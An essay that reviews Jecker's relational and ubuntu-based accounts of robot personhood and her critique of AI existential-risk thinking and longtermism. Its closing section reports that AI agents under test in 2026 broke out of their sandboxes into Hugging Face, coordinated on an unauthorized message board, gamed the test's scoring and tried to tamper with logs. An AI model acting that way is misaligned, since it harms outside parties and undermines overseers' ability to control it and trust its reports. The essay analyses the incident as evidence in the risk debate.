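The best repair is to separate moral status from partiality. A father who rescues his own daughter before a stranger's child needn't think she is worth more. The paper cites the philosopher Jeff McMahan's idea that a "tie of birth" connects human beings. Such a tie could permit people to save Josie first even if Klara-Q+ were her equal. But it would give Klara-Q+ no reason to save a human stranger before another robot, since she has no tie of birth to anyone. The claim that robots should also put humans first would need a different defence, perhaps that people have good reason to build them that way.

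### Gordon's objections

The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon called the account a step back, though in a note to *The African Relational Account of Social Robots* (2022) he says he is inclined to think that robots like those in the novels would be entitled to moral and legal personhood. Jecker and colleagues answered three objections from him.

One concerns intelligence, which they say matters morally when it serves social life but doesn't by itself make anything a person. Gordon points out that intelligence in a machine improves everything the machine does and can't be confined to one domain. They reply that this may be true but doesn't affect their claim. They are right, because how widely a machine applies its intelligence doesn't settle which uses of it matter morally.

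Gordon's objection about Adam is more serious. He thinks Adam did the right thing, because lying is wrong from an impersonal standpoint, and that any theory that denies Adam is a person must be "deeply wrong". Jecker and colleagues reply that Miranda lied out of loyalty, and that Adam deliberately ruined his family without giving them a chance to discuss it. They also say Miranda wanted to stop a man who had raped and murdered from doing so again, although their first paper says her friend killed herself.

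Even if Adam behaved badly, it is hard to see why that would reduce what others owe him. People who betray their families still have a claim not to have their heads smashed in. The account could also penalize a whistleblower whose colleagues hate her for exposing a fraud. It can avoid that result because it denies personhood to a robot that fits in well with a gang of criminals, so being pro-social must mean more than being popular. But the account then needs a standard for what is good for a community, and Gordon could argue that exposing perjury meets it.

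The remaining objection is about the cases where Jecker and colleagues would save the robot. In the original paper, they would save Klara over an unreformable Hitler or Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader tried for war crimes. Gordon asks why they draw the line at mass murderers and not at people who have killed fewer, and whether they would judge African warlords as harshly. They reply that they would judge Charles Taylor and Joseph Kony the same way, because they think Klara is a person and such men are not.

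This reason differs from the one in the original paper, which treated the crimes as a factor other than moral status that could outweigh the usual priority for humans. The change makes it harder to say when a human being loses that priority. Jecker and colleagues point out that Adam lost personhood without killing anyone, so a merely disloyal human being might lose it too, and might then rank below Klara. A newborn baby might also rank below her, because on Menkiti's view it hasn't yet grown into personhood. Jecker and colleagues insist that human beings who are not persons still deserve moral concern, but that alone doesn't put them ahead of a robot who is a person.

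### Whether a person must be able to feel

Many philosophers would say that Klara can't be a person unless she is sentient, meaning that there is something it is like to be her. Without feelings, she would only *act* kindly. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei reply that nobody understands consciousness well enough to use it as a test, and that many traditions don't require consciousness. Some African communities recognize duties to ancestors, and Western environmental philosophers have defended the moral standing of plants, species and ecosystems.

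These examples show that people can coherently care about things that don't feel, but that isn't enough to support the authors' conclusion. Few environmental philosophers think a wetland has the high status of a person, and ancestors were once conscious. Uncertainty about consciousness is a reason for caution about robots that might feel, but it doesn't show that feeling is irrelevant.

On kindness, the authors cite work on robotic carers in which real care consists in expressive behaviour and doesn't depend on inner states. This brings them close to Danaher's ethical behaviourism, with social conduct as the relevant behaviour. Klara is also a poor test of their claim. She narrates the novel, and readers may well think of her as a person because they follow her hopes and worries for three hundred pages. A better test would be a robot that behaves exactly as Klara does and has no inner life.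 Its destruction would be a loss to Josie, but it is hard to say what the robot would lose.

Cindy Friedman, a South African philosopher, also starts from ubuntu but is much less welcoming to robots. If people become fully human through communal relationships with other people, and robots can't share in such relationships, then robots that crowd out human company may stunt their users' moral growth. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei consider a related worry from the sociologist Sherry Turkle, that sociable robots let people avoid intimacy. They agree that robots can do harm, blame this partly on companies that design for profit, and call for better design. This reply addresses Turkle's worry better than Friedman's, because Friedman's objection would still apply to a well-designed robot that couldn't truly identify with anyone. The disagreement therefore depends on whether communing requires an inner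 life, which the maxim that a person is a person through other persons doesn't settle.

Another worry, from Gyekye, is that such accounts give communities too much power to decide who counts. The authors answer that people *should* keep final authority over a dangerous robot. They also borrow from the Bulsa of Ghana the idea that anything in a relationship with humans deserves some respect. On this view, Adam is not a mere object, and Charlie was wrong to attack him even if switching Adam off might have been justified.

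### From achievement to emergence

Two exchanges in 2024 led Jecker to say how far the relational view should go. Anna Puzio, a philosopher of technology, had argued that even consciousness and intelligence are relational, because they exist only in bodies that act in particular surroundings. Jecker called this view "extremely relational". She worried that it would spread responsibility for an operation across a surgeon and a surgical robot, whereas law and ordinary ethics hold individuals responsible. She also worried that it would undercut the complaint that machines replace human relationships, since no relationship would be purely human.

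Jecker suggested that one kind of self-awareness, a subject's sense that an experience is its own, might not be relational. She preferred to accept Puzio's view as metaphysics, if it is true, and to keep simpler ideas of persons for law and practical ethics. Puzio (2024) disagreed with her about law and practical ethics. Jecker's solution also fits awkwardly with her own work, because the 2022 paper uses ubuntu's account of what persons *are* to draw conclusions about how people should treat robots.

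The other exchange was with Paul Showler, who wanted to combine property-based and relational thinking and use each for different practical problems. Jecker replied that personhood is a *cluster concept*, meaning that different combinations of qualities can make something a person and no single quality is necessary. Showler's answer, *Universalism, Pluralism, and the Moral Status of Social Robots* (2024), is sympathetic to parts of this proposal but does not adopt all of it. Jecker's proposal departs from the 2022 table, which lists communing and pro-social virtues as necessary. On a cluster view, Adam could be a person because he feels and reasons, as Gordon thought. Klara's case still needs its own argument, since showing that sentience is unnecessary doesn't show that good relationships are enough.

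Jecker returned to robots in "Person, Not Thing" (2025). *What Is a Person?* (2025), her book with Atuire, introduces *emergent personhood*, the view that beings of the highest moral worth come into existence through relationships involving humans but are more than the sum of those relationships. On this view, every human being is equally a person from birth until death. In *Authors meet critics*, Jecker and Atuire (2025) say they take the importance of relationships from African philosophy and the moral equality of all humans from Western philosophy.

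This reverses an important part of the 2022 account. Hitler and Milošević are now persons, so the reply to Gordon that Klara comes first because they are not persons no longer works. The newborn baby is a person too. In *Personhood*, Jecker and Atuire trace the underlying problem to two strands in African thought, one that stresses excellent character and another that stresses moral qualities people have however they behave. The 2022 paper used the first strand to decide who has high moral status, which is why Adam's misconduct could count against him. In *Not all persons are persons, yet some non-persons are persons*, Sakr (2025) responds to their newer work by arguing that the word "person" is still ambiguous between two meanings.

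Jecker and Atuire still hold that a robot without any conscious states can be a person if its relationships with people are close and pro-social enough. But they now think a robot has to earn personhood, which every human being has from birth, and they continue to give humans priority.

To justify the difference, Jecker and Atuire appeal to a "family-like tie" among all human beings. In *Jecker and Atuire's African reflections on being a person*, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz finds three versions of this tie in their book: descent from other humans, sharing a human kind of life, and having mattered to someone. Metz argues that the three versions don't apply to exactly the same beings. Metz also doubts that every human being has full moral status, giving the example of an infant born without most of its brain.

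The three versions give different results when applied to robots, which Metz doesn't do. Descent and a human kind of life would explain why humans come first, though both look close to the species membership that Jecker and Atuire say they are not relying on. If having mattered to someone is what counts, Klara would qualify on the same terms as Josie. A much-loved teddy bear would also qualify, and an abandoned baby whom nobody had ever cared about might not.

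## Existential risk and Western bias in AI ethics

Jecker's use of Shinto and ubuntu is part of a wider complaint that ethicists treat Western ideas about machines as if everyone shared them. She and Eisuke Nakazawa of the University of Tokyo applied this complaint to official guidance on AI in *Bridging East-West Differences in Ethics Guidance for AI and Robotics* (2022), using Japan as their example of the East, and Europe and North America as their examples of the West.

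They start from a 2019 review in which Anna Jobin and colleagues examined 84 documents on AI ethics, mostly from companies and government agencies. Eleven values kept recurring:

- **In most of the documents:** transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, privacy
- **In a minority:** doing good, freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity, solidarity

Jobin and colleagues saw a "negativity bias" here, because the documents contain more about preventing harm than about doing good. Jecker and Nakazawa think it may also be a Western bias. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1921 Czech play *R.U.R.*, in which robots set out to exterminate humanity, and Western films from *Metropolis* to *The Terminator* have mostly kept to that theme. Mighty Atom, a popular comic-book robot in post-war Japan, is a friendly boy with a nuclear heart who defends the country. Jecker and Nakazawa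 also point to Japan's labour shortage, which robots might ease, and to Shinto.

The two authors recommend a hybrid that keeps all eleven values. They illustrate the neglected ones with examples from Japan's "moonshot" research programme, such as predicting disease early and robots that adapt to each user. The hybrid would temper Japanese enthusiasm with Western caution about worst cases, while keeping the optimistic Japanese view that some risks are worth taking.

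Weighing benefits as well as harms makes sense, but there is little evidence that the imbalance is Western. Dignity and autonomy are on the Japanese side of the list, though both are central to Western ethics and Jecker has criticized Western robotics for placing too much weight on autonomy. Japan was also well represented in Jobin's review. Jecker's later paper on existential risk reports that the United States and Britain produced over a third of the guidance and that Japan came next, while African and South American countries produced none. Showing a Western bias would require comparing the Japanese documents with the Western ones. In *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, Danit Gal sees Japan's official principles moving towards treating AI as a tool, even as Japanese society looks for machines that resemble partners.

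### Is affection for machines Japanese?

Jecker and Nakazawa cite a 2020 Pew Research Center survey that asked whether AI had been good for society. The share who said yes was 72% in Singapore, 69% in South Korea, 67% in India, 66% in Taiwan and 65% in Japan, but only 47% in the United States. Shinto can't account for this gap, since Japan has the lowest figure of the five Asian publics. A 2023 Ipsos survey, which Jecker cites in the later paper, found people least nervous about AI in Japan, Korea and Eastern Europe. The Eastern European result doesn't fit a contrast between Japanese and Judeo-Christian outlooks.

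The philosopher Makoto Kureha has examined the idea that Japanese people have a special bond with machines. Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), separates believing that a thing has a soul from feeling friendly towards it. Someone who hits a faulty television may be treating it as alive, but not as a friend. Japanese students do agree more often than British, Irish or American students that objects can have souls. The studies of friendliness that Kureha collects point the other way:

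- In an online survey across seven countries (2007), Americans had the most positive attitudes to robots.
- Japanese students had weaker images of robots, good or bad, than Korean and American students (2008).
- Japanese academics were more positive than American ones on a questionnaire, but a test of unconscious associations found no difference (2009).
- Japanese and European students were equally positive (2014).

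These results don't contradict Pew's, because several of the samples consist of students or academics, and attitudes to robots are not the same as views about AI's effect on society. Japanese people may be fairly optimistic about AI without being unusually fond of robots. They do seem more willing to accept robots that look human, which helps Jecker's case for humanlike companions in Japan.

Kureha also warns that praise for Japan's attitude to robots can hide problems. He cites the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, who connects the country's enthusiasm for robots with its reluctance to admit immigrants. Jecker has recommended Japan as a model and defended care robots partly by pointing to the abuse of migrant carers, but on Robertson's account, favoring robots may simply keep those workers out.

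### The case against "calamity thinking"

Two years later, Jecker extended the charge of negativity to the debate about human extinction in *AI and the falling sky* (2024), written with Atuire, Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, Vardit Ravitsky and Anita Ho. The paper begins with a Buddhist tale about a hare that feels a fruit fall on its head, decides the earth is ending and starts a stampede.

They take their definition of existential risk, or X-Risk, from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. An X-Risk threatens either to end intelligent life that began on Earth or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically. The authors admit that this leaves the thresholds vague, but they like its breadth. They don't deny that AI poses such a risk. They say people should take it seriously alongside other concerns, which they call looking through a "wide-angle lens":

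| Concern | What the authors recommend |
|---|---|
| An AI system that could wipe out humanity | Take it seriously, without assuming that longtermism is the best response |
| Nuclear weapons, pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, climate change | Study how these risks interact, and build international solidarity |
| Algorithmic bias, hallucinations, displaced creative work, misinformation, threats to privacy | Attend to the effects on vulnerable people, and develop robust governance |
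| "X-Benefits", such as faster progress on drugs and green technology | Weigh them together with the risks |

The hare is a poor fit for this position because the hare was wrong. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues are harsher still in a blog post, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, where they complain that catastrophizing "sells too well" and makes bias or invasions of privacy look trivial.

Many of the best-known warnings come from people who build or fund AI. The paper quotes Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and notes that leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. AI companies profit from AI, so Jecker and colleagues see a conflict of interest in relying on them for ethical guidance. They add that people in rich Western countries may favour the concerns of their own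 societies without noticing.

That is a reason to seek independent advice, but it doesn't show that the warnings are exaggerated. The authors also quote Stephen Hawking, who had no AI company to promote. A company may want its product to sound either powerful or safe. Claims about benefits raise the same conflict, and the paper's leading example of an X-Benefit is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

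### Longtermism and the people who would die

The paper also criticizes longtermism, which is popular in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using the best available evidence. The philosopher William MacAskill defines longtermism as the view that improving the distant future is among today's most important moral tasks. Toby Ord defends it on the grounds that future people may vastly outnumber those alive today. MacAskill asks readers to imagine living every human life, past and future, and to consider what they would want the present generation to do.

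Jecker and colleagues object that longtermists claim to speak for all humanity but come from a narrow part of it. They cite *Time* magazine's portrait of the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties with a degree, living in North America or Europe. They also argue that longtermism rests on utilitarian impartiality, whereas many non-Western traditions begin from relationships. An ethic such as ubuntu, they say, would allow some partiality towards people living now. They worry most that counting trillions of future lives could be used to justify sacrificing the rights of present people.

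The description of effective altruists gives them a reason to consult more widely, but not to think they are wrong about the future. The appeal to African ethics supports both sides. The authors cite the philosopher Kevin Behrens, who finds in African thought a sense of family that includes past, present and future generations. Such a family has a strong reason to make sure that its future members are born.

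MacAskill compares longtermists with abolitionists and feminists, whom later generations thank. Jecker and colleagues reply that those movements fought injustices of their own time, and that people who never exist because AI has ended humanity "are not wronged by never having existed". Many philosophers would agree with the second claim, but it leaves out everyone alive when the catastrophe comes, and killing them would wrong them in the most ordinary sense. It also leaves out the other half of the paper's definition of existential risk, in which people survive in drastically worse conditions.

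The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Long-termism vs existential risk* that people can fear extinction without being longtermists. If AI might kill everyone within a few decades, nobody needs an argument about distant generations to care. Partiality towards the living, which Jecker and her colleagues defend, would then be a reason to make preventing extinction a high priority. How high depends on how likely and how near extinction is, and longtermism doesn't settle either question.

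The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published commentaries on the paper. Tumilty (2024), in *A Sleight of Hand*, sides with Jecker, arguing that longtermists let uncertain benefits to an unlimited number of future people outweigh concrete harms now, and that this often serves their status and profits. Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*, also worry about "strong" longtermism, which arguably puts future needs before present ones. They propose a "multigenerational bioethics" that considers the welfare of both present and future people and draws on several ethical traditions. Their proposal is closer to Behrens's family of generations than Jecker's emphasis on the present, but it still needs a rule for when the generations' interests conflict.

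### Other dangers and possible benefits

Jecker and colleagues argue that the response to AI should be in proportion to the response to other threats. They say it would be inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections. The argument depends on these threats being at least as likely as AI to become existential, which they call "a plausible assumption" without giving estimates. Several of the effects they describe, such as famine and the loss of entire communities, would be terrible but not existential by their own definition. They also say that most discussions of AI X-Risk ignore other X-Risks, yet the 2023 statement they quote mentions pandemics and nuclear war in the same sentence as AI.

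A 2022 tournament collected estimates of threats to humanity up to 2100 from experts on particular risks and from "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Both groups thought AI was a more likely cause than nuclear war, which counts against the paper's assumption. But Karger (2023) reports in *Forecasting existential risks* that the 169 participants disagreed more about AI than about anything else, and that months of argument hardly brought them closer, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

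Those who put extinction first can reply that they don't need exact figures. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, but his principle also applies to Jecker's demand for proportion. Governments that do too little about nuclear weapons can become consistent by doing more about them, without doing less about AI. Jecker and her colleagues would probably accept this, since they favour stronger international institutions that could help with every threat at once.

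They also think that AI's X-Benefits are at least as likely as its X-Risks. Besides AlphaFold, their examples include halicin and abaucin, two antibiotics that researchers found with AI's help. Slowing AI down could deprive people of such drugs, and some patients would die waiting. But the two sides aren't symmetrical, because society can still enjoy a benefit that comes ten years late but can't recover from extinction. A new antibiotic also isn't an existential benefit unless it helps prevent an existential catastrophe. The authors admit that longtermists could allow narrow AI while opposing more advanced systems, but reply that it might be impossible to tell in practice which research is dangerous. Their own examples weaken this reply, because AlphaFold and the antibiotic searches were narrow applications.

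The evidence is strongest for harms already happening. In a preliminary study, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender. A US court fined a lawyer $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The average American household can generate a data point every six seconds, while the average one in Mozambique, where about 90% of people lack internet access, generates none. Developers who train AI on this data will tend to overlook what Mozambicans need.

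Jecker and colleagues also cite a *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists about AI, in which 58% worried about entrenched bias and 55% about easier fraud. They stress that the scientists were concerned about near-term risks and not extinction. But the poll was about AI tools in science, so it is weak evidence of how the same people would rank biased software against a threat to humanity.

### Do warnings distract?

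The paper's central claim is that X-Risk diverts attention from present harms by grabbing headlines. The authors support this causal claim mostly by citing other critics who believe it. The following year, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Except for a control group, which read nothing, each participant read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style. Depending on the study, participants then rated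 whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they increased ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms by 0.18. In the third study, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. One result from the second study favours Jecker, as people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple tests, this narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051), and it didn't recur in the larger third study.

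*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post critical of the distraction argument, treats the experiments as refuting it. That goes too far, because the participants read a handful of headlines once, while Jecker is worried about years of coverage. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, whereas a parliament or research funder has limited time and money and must choose among risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more carefully that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

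Existential risk has reached those agendas. *Big bang, low bar* mentions discussions in the White House and Downing Street before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues, much as Jecker does, that people should not dismiss existential risk but should question why it comes first when misinformation is already doing damage in countries such as Kenya.

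Bao and colleagues, in another commentary on the paper, doubt that much has been lost. They argue that X-Risk gets a lot of attention but not a matching share of resources, and they suggest using its appeal to interest people in AI ethics as a whole. If they are right about resources, work on X-Risk can't have taken much money from other work. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. This makes Bao and colleagues' suggestion look less promising. It also counts against Jecker's complaint that catastrophe "sells too well", at least with the general public.

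Jecker and her co-authors answered the commentaries in the same issue with a two-page reply, *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)* (2024), whose title repeats the accusation of neglect.

### Evidence from 2026

Jecker and colleagues wrote that people who forecast existential risk from AI cannot draw on empirical evidence, unlike those who study other serious risks. They quoted the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had pointed out that there are statistics on asteroid strikes but none on AI catastrophes. That is still true, but there is now some evidence about how AI systems escape control.

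In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Two staff members of the independent evaluator METR and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorized message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board. They worked together on ways to trick the test's scoring system and tried to tamper with logs.

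People who warn about losing control of AI have long assumed that agents could get around their isolation, cooperate without permission and mislead the people checking them. The incident shows that agents can do all three. We can't estimate the probability of extinction from it, because overpowering humanity would take far more than cheating on a test, and the investigators did not find agents attempting it.

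The attack also belongs in two rows of Jecker's table, since it harmed a company in the present and is evidence about a larger danger. The paper includes a formula from hazard analysis that applies to both: risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability. Keeping agents properly isolated reduces exposure both to another break-in and to something much worse.
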